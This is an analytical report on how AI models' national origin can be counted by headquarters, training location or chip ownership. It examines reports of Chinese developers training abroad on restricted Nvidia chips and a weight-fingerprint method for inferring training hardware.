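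Jais is a language model for Arabic and English from August 2023. Inception, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, developed it with a university in Abu Dhabi and the Californian chip company Cerebras. They trained it on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in Santa Clara, California, that G42 owns and Cerebras operates. The run was therefore American under the location rule and Emirati under the ownership rule. The headquarters rule makes the model multinational because Cerebras was one of the developers. The first version had 13 billion weights and trained on 395 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, below the large-scale threshold.

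Falcon-180B, also from 2023, was developed by the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi, but counts as American under the ownership rule because the institute rented the chips from Amazon. The run used up to 4,096 A100 chips and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train 180 billion weights on 3.5 trillion tokens. Amazon's ownership doesn't establish where the chips were, because Amazon rents out machines in many countries.

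Stability AI, a London company, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 on Amazon machines in the eastern United States. The model's documentation lists 200,000 hours on A100 chips, or about 9 × 10^22 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. At 45 percent, the run would just pass the large-scale threshold.

| Model | Headquarters rule | Location rule | Ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais (13 billion weights) | Multinational (United Arab Emirates and United States) | United States | United Arab Emirates |
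| Falcon-180B | United Arab Emirates | Not settled by the choice of Amazon | United States |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | United Kingdom | United States | United States |

Of the three, only Falcon-180B is clearly large-scale, and moving it to the United States would reduce China's lead in Epoch AI's September 2025 chart only from 18 models to 17. But the chart has about 70 models that each come from a single country other than the United States or China. If at least 19 of them (27 percent) ran on American-owned machines, and no other model changed country, the United States would lead under the ownership rule. That is plausible, since five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. It is far from certain, because some of the developers of these models could have used public supercomputers at home, like the French one used to train BLOOM.

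## How much do Chinese developers train outside China?

The headquarters rule counts a Beijing company's model as Chinese no matter where the company trained it. Some Chinese developers train outside China, mostly on rented Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow them to buy. Unnamed sources have said this of Alibaba and ByteDance, and an American official has said that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, probably did it too. Nobody has published a count of Chinese developers' runs outside China. Most of the public evidence shows only that a company had access to certain chips, not that it trained a model on them.

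### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. The article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to requests for comment.

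These sources described training and not just rentals, so their account is probably the best public evidence that large Chinese developers train abroad. But the evidence is thin, because the article does not specify which versions of Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao models the companies trained in Southeast Asia, or whether whole runs took place there.

DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, according to people familiar with the company. It had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips there before the American bans took effect. It was also working with Huawei to develop Chinese chips for training, and Huawei had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou.

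Contracts are firmer evidence than unnamed sources, but they show only that a developer had access to chips, not how it used them. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal revealed in a filing. Nscale, a British cloud company, gave Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a data center in Norway. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale did not mention ByteDance in its filings for an American stock-market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

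A model trained under this contract would be Chinese by headquarters, Norwegian by location and, if Nscale owns the chips, British by ownership. It would be Singaporean in a dataset that listed Spring as the developer.

The contract was also big enough to matter. A B200 is roughly 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, so 2,000 of them equal about 5,000 H100s, each with a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take:

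10^25 / (5,000 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only four Chinese models above that size. ByteDance could have trained a fifth in two months on the chips in Norway, or it could have used those chips only to run its existing products.

Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, signed a larger deal in December 2025, agreeing to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state had also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Again, neither finding identifies a training run.

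### Kimi K3 and the machines in Thailand

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16, 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and accessing other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying.

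The sentence about Thailand is weaker than the accusation in many headlines that Moonshot had built K3 with the banned chips. It is qualified with "likely", refers to Moonshot's models in general, and gives no dates or number of chips. It also mentions servers that Moonshot acquired, without giving their location. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise describes the government's case as involving both purchased Blackwell systems and time rented on foreign clouds. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips, some or all of the run could have taken place on the purchased machines.

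Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on the accusation. The day before Kratsios's post, Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin had answered a different criticism, that K3 was distilled from other companies' models. According to 林 (2026), in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*, Huang credited K3's progress to original work on its architecture but did not discuss where Moonshot trained it. Kratsios repeated the distillation charge, naming Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the source. He gave no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable's outputs, as Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

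The day after the post, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, objected to politicizing technology and attributed China's progress in AI partly to self-reliance. Neither comment was a denial that Moonshot used machines in Thailand.

K3 is almost certainly a large-scale model. Even if it used just 1 percent of its weights (28 billion) for each token, it would cross 10^23 FLOP after about 600 billion tokens, far fewer than developers now use for leading models. Its nationality under each rule is as follows:

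| Rule | Kimi K3 counts for | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | China | Nothing in dispute, since Moonshot's head office is in Beijing |
| Affiliation | China | A credited author at a foreign institution |
| Location | Thailand, China, both, or another country | Where the machines that performed the run stood |
| Ownership | China if Moonshot owned the machines, otherwise the cloud company's home country | Who owned the machines, including any in Thailand |

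The dispute therefore does not change K3's place in the published rankings, which are based on headquarters or affiliation. Under the location rule, it would be premature to attribute the run to Thailand because one official said it "likely" took place there. A cautious approach would be to leave the location blank in a dataset or mark it as alleged.

### Later reports from 2026

In August 2026 the Chinese business magazine Caijing cited several people in the data-center business who said quite a few Chinese AI companies had settled on a compromise, which it called 外训内推, or roughly "train abroad, serve at home". The companies train in foreign data centers, where they can get the best chips, and use machines in China for inference, the less demanding work of answering users' requests. Another person in the industry had spent the previous year or two helping Chinese companies inspect data centers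 in Southeast Asia. Caijing's article, which also appeared as 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, did not name the companies or say how many followed the pattern.

In November, CNBC reported that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center about renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, the company mainly wanted them for inference, though it also asked about training. Three days after K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand for inference was close to the limit of its existing machines. According to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, it was also planning a significantly larger model, Kimi K4, and looking for more Blackwell chips.

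Some of the restricted chips that reports link to Moonshot are in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes financing documents, obtained by Bloomberg, for an August deal to rent 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company called Lingmeixin. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips. The rental began after K3's release, so it has no bearing on where that model was trained. Any later run on these servers would count as Chinese under both the location and ownership rules.

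By then, companies were hurrying to secure foreign capacity. Reuters reported on November 12 that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in Nvidia capacity abroad, and that other companies had asked data-center operators about reserving some. The report, which The Business Times published as *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), cited three unnamed people who said companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead Washington to restrict remote use of the company's chips. The United States announced such a rule later that month, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

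These reports need to be read with care because companies inquire about more capacity than they rent, and may never train on what they rent. The Indonesian deal, for example, was poor evidence of training runs in Indonesia even before Moonshot canceled it.

### Why developers train abroad

Until the rule of November 2026, American export controls depended mainly on a chip's destination and placed few limits on who could use it remotely. Nvidia could not ship a Blackwell chip to Beijing, but a data center in Malaysia could lawfully buy one, and a customer in Beijing could send it a training job over the internet. A broader rule from the Biden administration would have closed this gap, but the Trump administration scrapped it in 2025.

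Caijing lists three exceptions that could bring penalties even under the older rules. A company on an American sanctions or restricted-trade list could not rent controlled chips without permission. A customer could not hide its real owner behind a shell company or give the cloud provider false documents. And nobody could move the chips into China. Outside these cases, a Chinese company could usually rent a chip that it was not allowed to buy.

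The chips that developers could legally buy in China were much worse than those available abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how the legal options for buyers in China shrank. The controls of October 2022 stopped sales of Nvidia's A100, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but about the same computing speed as the A100 and H100. A revision in October 2023 stopped sales of those too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed. By 2026, Chinese customers could buy H200s with American approval, reportedly up to 75,000 each, but renting had no such cap.

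Restricted chips are also expensive inside China. According to the disputed Qingyang documents, Moonshot would have paid about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly four and a half times the American price. If $2 million is typical, a developer could save a great deal by using chips abroad, even after paying for data transfers and the foreign operator's profit.

China can be short of good chips and still have unused data center capacity. Chinese data centers had filled an average of 71 percent of their rack space in June 2026, according to official figures quoted in Caijing. Experts told the magazine that China had plenty of low-end and mid-range computing but not enough high-end machines to train very large models.

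Southeast Asia has quickly added data centers to meet this demand. In the Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, contracted data-center capacity rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. The Carnegie Endowment expects much of the region's new computing to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. Because these contracts are long, some Chinese work will probably remain there even if China's own chips improve.

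### What keeps training in China

Chinese data rules are one constraint on training abroad. According to industry insiders in the Financial Times article, Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country. For example, if a Chinese bank wants a model adapted to its customer records, that training has to take place in China.

The effect on large runs is probably smaller, because pretraining relies heavily on public text. A developer could pretrain a model in Malaysia, then bring the weights back to China and fine-tune them on private data. Most of the FLOP would still count for Malaysia under the location rule.

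China also restricts imports of Nvidia chips. Ferreira reports that Moonshot circumvented these controls as well as the American ones. Import controls discourage companies from installing Nvidia chips in China but do not stop them from renting the same chips elsewhere, so the controls alone could push more training abroad. The government would presumably prefer developers to train at home on Chinese chips, as DeepSeek was trying to do with Huawei.

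Training on Chinese chips is becoming more practical. In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon opened a cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI chips. Experts quoted by Caijing said Chinese chips still lagged in speed and software but were improving quickly. A developer that has already written its training software for Nvidia chips would still have to adapt it.

### How much capacity do Chinese companies rent?

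*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated in May that Chinese companies rented between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, the widest published range. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists reported, and King thinks the true number is probably near it if the reports are accurate.

For the upper figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. He subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million, and then the capacity that leading American developers use, which leaves about 11 million. After some further sorting of Nvidia's smaller customers, about 9 million remain that anyone could rent. Chinese companies could be using all of this capacity only if no other commercial customer used any, so the upper figure is a ceiling and not a plausible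 estimate.

ChinaTalk tried to estimate all the compute available to China in two ways. In one article, Aqib Zakaria counted chips by source:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to machines abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
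| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Remote access is the largest item, at 36 percent of the total, and Zakaria calls it the most uncertain. The figure comes from a simulation that draws repeatedly from ranges for known projects, then applies a multiplier, necessarily a guess, for projects that nobody has discovered. The range for one cluster, which ByteDance and the American company Oracle are building in Johor, affects the result more than any other range.

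A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out, lends some support to the domestic part of the count but can't be used to check the remote part. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, reasonably close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria found inside China.

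In ChinaTalk's other article, Nick Corvino started from the work that China's AI systems do. Corvino estimated that inference requires the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Inference chips are busy about 55 percent of the time, by this estimate, so China would need about 431,000 of them. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has obtained are working at any moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or waiting between runs:

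558,000 / 0.20 = 2.8 million

The two articles thus reach the same total, though their authors did not compare figures until both had finished. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino's total depends on the assumed percentage of chips at work. It would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. Corvino acknowledges that this percentage is a contested guess and that the two estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

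If Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, their share of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide is 14 percent when counted by user. This is higher than the estimates of about 10 percent by location and 9 percent by ownership, mainly because it includes machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why rented capacity does not give a share of runs

Even if 36 percent of China's compute is abroad, the estimates are compatible with almost any share of its training runs being abroad, because training needs so little of the total compute.

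Corvino's training figure shows this. It starts with DeepSeek's published 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model, increased by half in case the company reported too little. Allowing for several runs a year at each of five major developers, and for smaller developers, state projects, image and video models, and experiments, Corvino arrived at 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters work for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours:

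298 million / 2,336 = about 128,000 H100-equivalents

King's lower figure for rented capacity is five times that, and Zakaria's median is eight times. By these estimates, all Chinese training could fit on rented machines abroad and leave most of their capacity free. It could also fit on chips in China, where Zakaria's count includes about 116,000 legally bought H800s and 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Many of the smuggled chips may be hard to combine into large clusters, however, because Nvidia would not service them.

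The estimates also don't separate training from other uses. Alibaba and ByteDance use Southeast Asian data centers both to train models and to serve customers outside China, and Moonshot wanted European chips mainly for inference. The split between training and other uses is seldom clear from a rental contract, and it may change from month to month.

Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use much of the rented compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disagreed, and seems right about runs at a single site. The chips in a cluster have to exchange data constantly, but the developers in Beijing only have to send instructions and check results. Latency would be a serious problem for a single run spread across scattered data centers. It doesn't rule out training at a large cluster in Johor, and the Financial Times's sources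 said that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training in the region.

Sales records do not show how much Chinese developers train outside China either. Singapore accounts for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address, but more than 99 percent of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere.

### What if 10, 30 or 50 percent of runs were offshore?

The following exercise is an illustration, not an estimate. Epoch AI's chart of large-scale models gained about 62 Chinese models between the end of 2024 and early September 2025. The exercise treats each as one run and moves an invented share of them abroad. All other models are still assigned by the headquarters rule, under which the United States has 42 models for the same months and 151 since 2020.

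| Invented offshore share | Runs that move | China, 2025 | China, since 2020 | Malaysia's gain if it hosted all of them | Gain for Malaysia and Thailand each, if they split them equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 62 | 169 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 6 | 56 | 163 | 6 | 3 |
| 30% | 19 | 43 | 150 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 31 | 31 | 138 | 31 | 15.5 |

At 10 percent, little changes for China, but six runs would be a noticeable total for Malaysia, since the United Kingdom has only nine in the chart. At 30 percent, China's total falls one below the American total, a gap too small to mean much because the data are smoothed. Malaysia would have at least 19 runs, more than twice the British total. At 50 percent, the United States leads by 13, and China's share of all 453 models drops from 37 to 30 percent.

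The ranking of countries since 2020 changes once more than 18 of the 62 runs (29 percent) are attributed to a different country. For 2025 alone, it changes after 20 (32 percent).

Fewer runs would be enough to put the United States ahead if American companies owned the machines and the ownership rule applied. Each run would move from China's total to the American one, closing the gap by two, so ten runs, or 16 percent of the 62, would be enough. None of the training would have to take place in the United States. If Oracle owns the chips it provides to ByteDance in Johor, for example, runs on them are Malaysian by location and American by ownership.

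The larger percentages seem less likely for these 62 models than for more recent ones. Some came out before the H20 restriction of April 2025, and offshore training grew steadily after that restriction, according to the Financial Times's sources. Others came out within a few months of it, so their developers may have planned or started the training earlier. Developers of models from late 2025 and 2026 had more time to move training offshore.

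Counting runs may also understate how much computation moved. Developers have the strongest reason to go abroad for their largest runs, which need the best chips. Suppose 6 of the 62 runs were offshore and took 10^25 FLOP each, while the other 56 took 5 × 10^23 FLOP each in China. Only 10 percent of the runs would be offshore, but they would account for 68 percent of the compute:

(6 × 10^25) / (6 × 10^25 + 56 × 5 × 10^23) = 68 percent

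## Can outsiders tell where a model was trained?

Outsiders usually can't tell where a model was trained unless the developer names the site. They can sometimes work out what kind of chip the developer used, or which machines it had arranged to rent. Neither establishes the location, because the same Nvidia chip could be running in Malaysia, Norway or western China.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

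The best evidence is a developer's statement naming the facility, especially if someone else can confirm it. In BLOOM's case, the French bodies that donated the computing time could confirm BigScience's account. But a developer that has evaded export controls has good reason to stay silent or mislead, so statements are least useful in the disputed cases.

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how much they reveal about location.

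| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer names the facility | BLOOM | Location and usually the owner | Whether every stage ran there |
| A contract or company filing | ByteDance's access to chips in Norway | Access to machines at a known site | Whether the company trained anything on them |
| Unnamed press sources | Alibaba and ByteDance training in Southeast Asia | Location, if the sources are right | Which models, and how much of each run |
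| An official's allegation | Kimi K3 and the machines in Thailand | Location, if the intelligence is right | The basis for the claim |
| The developer names the chip | DeepSeek-V3 | The type of chip | Location and owner |
| Traces in published weights | DeepSeek V4 | The type of chip that created the starting values | Later training, location and owner |

The order of the two middle rows is debatable. An official may have seen intelligence that no journalist has, but rarely shows it and may want to justify a policy. Journalists' sources have their own motives, though a reporter can compare several sources. The evidence in the last row is unusual because anyone with the right chips can repeat part of the work. It ranks last only because it doesn't directly show where a model was trained.

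### How often developers name their chips

*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of early May 2026. The researchers' software searched each model's card (the descriptive page that accompanies a model) and any linked scientific paper or code repository for terms associated with particular chipmakers, such as "CUDA", the name of Nvidia's programming software. Strong terms were enough to identify the chipmaker. When the evidence was weaker, a language model decided.

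The software found signs of Nvidia hardware in 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41 percent. It found no sign of any training hardware in at least 40 percent of models, so at most about 19 percent showed signs of only other makers' chips.

The true disclosure rate may be lower, because a mention of CUDA can simply mean that the code runs on Nvidia chips. For example, a developer could train a model on Google's chips but include CUDA instructions for users, and a search for "CUDA" might then record Nvidia as the training hardware.

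Ríos and colleagues report which chips each major developer has used but not disclosure rates by developer or country, which could be calculated from their public data. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory whose training documents named Huawei's Ascend chips, although press reports have linked other Chinese developers to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither discloses which chips trained which model. The researchers note that Epoch AI's notable-models data include training hardware for only 38 percent of closed models, whose weights are not public.

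Even if developers fully disclosed their chips, we could not calculate national shares under the location rule. If a model card lists "H100", the model could have been trained in any of dozens of countries. If it names a type of Amazon rental server, it identifies the chips' owner but not the data center. Developers would have to add only a little more. Stable Diffusion 2's documentation, for example, gives the cloud company and region along with the chip and the number of hours.

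### How a chip leaves traces in a model

On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published a way to identify hardware that developers haven't disclosed. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* relies on the models' published weights, not on leaked documents or inside sources.

A computer calculates a model's random-looking starting weights from a number called the seed, using a formula called a pseudorandom number generator. The same seed and settings always produce the same values. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains why the type of chip matters. The chip divides the job among many threads, which run in parallel. Each thread has its own list of numbers, determined by the seed, and the threads take turns filling positions in the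 model.

Here is a simplified example with three threads on one chip and four on another. "A2" means the second number on thread A's list.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

After the third position, the two chips never put the same number in the same place. Real chips behave similarly with far more threads. In PyTorch, the widely used training software that DePue studied, a large enough job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores:

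| Nvidia chips | Generation | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

Training then changes most of the weights but leaves a few nearly unchanged. A language model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and some tokens never appear in the training text, so their rows can stay almost exactly as the chip created them. Other weights keep only a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values.

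DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced these remains, then tested it, without further adjustment, on weights left out of the search. Unemployment Labs calculates that, with so many attempts, the best match from luck alone would be about 8 standard deviations above average. The strongest results for the six models that matched Blackwell were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above average, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

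For two of the six models, DePue also generated the starting values on real chips. The Russian technology site SecurityLab reports in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (2026) that a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost perfectly, including 445 that matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

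### Eleven models from four companies

The main results cover eleven models from four Chinese companies. Five match Hopper and six match Blackwell, which requires an American license for export to China. No one has reported such a license.

| Company | Hopper | Blackwell (B200 or B300) | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | V4-Pro (April 2026) |
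| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2.5 (January 2026) | – | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | – |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | – | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro have the same seed, and K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. The six Blackwell models therefore probably come from five separate pretraining runs.

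The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper chips. This is consistent with the Financial Times's report that Alibaba trains in Southeast Asia, because the method can't distinguish an H800 in China from an H100 in a foreign data center. For the same reason, it can confirm that DeepSeek trained V3 on Hopper chips but can't confirm DeepSeek's statement that they were H800s.

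DePue checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and every result was consistent with the disclosure. If those 24 were a random sample, an error rate of up to about 12 percent would still be compatible with a perfect score, though the very strong matches suggest that the true rate is much lower.

### From starting values to a training run

Several news reports went further than the evidence. Tom's Hardware, for example, reported in a headline that researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using banned chips. The traces show only which chip created a model's starting values, and a developer could create those values on one machine and train the model on another.

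Creating the starting values is a tiny part of the work in a large run, and a developer would naturally do it on the cluster reserved for that run. Doing it elsewhere would be odd but possible, so Unemployment Labs treats its results as support for training on Blackwell but not proof.

Some models have passed through several kinds of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, has older weights that match Hopper and a small part that matches the B200 or B300. The Shenzhen government has also announced that a Huawei-led team further trained DeepSeek's largest V4 model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the model's weights, but the rows for unused tokens might have changed very little. If so, its version would still match Blackwell despite its latest training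 on Huawei chips. Similarly, a model that an American company built on Qwen's weights could carry traces of Alibaba's hardware.

Another possible explanation is AMD's MI300X, which a developer could configure to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. DePue confirmed that this would produce the same layout. To test this explanation, he compared tiny differences in how Nvidia and AMD chips carry out one calculation. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two makers' results would differ for 377 values. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models. Owen reports that DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. The MI300X is also subject to American export restrictions, so its use would still imply access to restricted hardware.

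DePue published code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the tests. As of November 16, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings, according to SecurityLab.

The method works only on models with published weights, which excludes most leading American models. It also works only if the developer used software that fills the weights in a known pattern. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has no Nvidia traces, which fits the company's account of training on specialized AI chips but doesn't prove it. A developer that knows about the method could presumably defeat it by replacing the unused rows and creating the remaining starting values on an ordinary processor. The traces may therefore be more informative about models from before November 2026 than about later ones.

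DePue's estimates of chip numbers are much weaker than the matches. He divided each run's estimated FLOP by the amount one chip could perform during the run at 35 percent utilization, usually assuming that the run lasted two to three months. This gives 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for Kimi K3 and 2,000 to 2,500 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the full ranges extend to 8,000 and 6,000. For DeepSeek-V3, the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which is consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But SecurityLab quoted about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, so Unemployment Labs has probably revised its figures since publication.

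The estimates can't show where the chips were. Tencent's rental deal alone covers several times as many B200s as the best estimate for any of these runs. Smugglers could also have supplied enough chips, if Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is even roughly right.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek V4 is the most disputed case because the allegations about it include chip smuggling. The training run probably took place in China if DeepSeek used smuggled chips, but it may have taken place abroad if the company rented chips.

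In December 2025, four months before V4's release, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* summarizes the account of six unnamed sources. They said shell companies bought Nvidia servers for a data center in Southeast Asia and set them up properly. After contractors inspected the site, smugglers allegedly took the servers apart and moved them to China.

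DeepSeek did not respond to The Information's request for comment, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said it had not seen any substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" or received tips about them. It added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive." Nvidia was responding to one alleged method of smuggling, long before anyone had examined V4's weights. In that reply, it did not deny that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, and it did not address rental.

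In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The allegation is about the type of chip and could be true whether DeepSeek smuggled the chips or rented them.

Ríos and colleagues cite other reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but they note that DeepSeek had not disclosed any training on Huawei's Ascend chips in its model cards or technical reports. It did disclose using Nvidia H800s, but for V3. Li (2026) writes in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to make Huawei chips the core training hardware for its next model, which could extend a partnership that has so far centered on inference. If Li is correct, DeepSeek probably did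 little of V4's pretraining on Huawei chips.

The traces make the official's claim about Blackwell much more credible. They also show that neither H800s nor Huawei chips created V4-Flash's starting values. For V4-Pro, the evidence against H800s is just as strong, but DePue has not completely ruled out AMD. H800s or Huawei chips could still have done some of the later training.

The result also means that the Financial Times's account, in which DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips acquired before the bans, is incomplete for V4. Blackwell chips can't have come from that supply. Either someone brought them into China without a reported license, or DeepSeek used Blackwell machines abroad for at least part of the work.

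The two layouts give a weak clue about where the models were trained. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, so DeepSeek had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. The Information's sources said that smugglers preferred servers with eight chips, such as those built around the B200, because full racks of GB200s are harder to move. V4-Flash therefore fits the smuggling account better than V4-Pro does. But cloud companies rent out B200s too, and a preference for small servers doesn't rule out smuggling larger ones.

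At least three histories are compatible with the traces, and each would lead to a different entry in a national count:

| Possible history of V4 | Location rule | Ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained on smuggled chips that it owned in China | China | China |
| DeepSeek rented chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company | Malaysia | Singapore |
| DeepSeek created the starting values on rented chips abroad, then trained on its own chips in China | Almost entirely China | Almost entirely China |

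The third case is the least likely, for the practical reasons given above. Choosing between the first two requires evidence about particular machines. Сизов (2026), in *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, notes that the chips may have been in an offshore data center and that the study does not establish a breach of export law. V4 counts as Chinese under the headquarters rule in all three cases.

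### What would establish a location

An auditor with access to a developer's records could settle most cases. The records would have to identify the machines used at each stage, with dates and chip-hours. The auditor could then check whether they account for the whole run. Suppose a model's size and training data imply 2,500 chips working for 75 days:

2,500 × 75 × 24 = 4.5 million chip-hours

If the records for a Malaysian site show only 2 million, either the estimate is wrong or more than half the training happened somewhere else. This check would require a fairly precise estimate, so the auditor would also need the developer's figures for training data and utilization.

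Cloud providers could supply a second set of records. They know which customer rented which machines and where those machines are, but they may not know what the customer ran on them, or who is behind a customer that rents through a subsidiary or shell company. A provider's report, whether voluntary or required by law, would therefore be most useful alongside the developer's own records.

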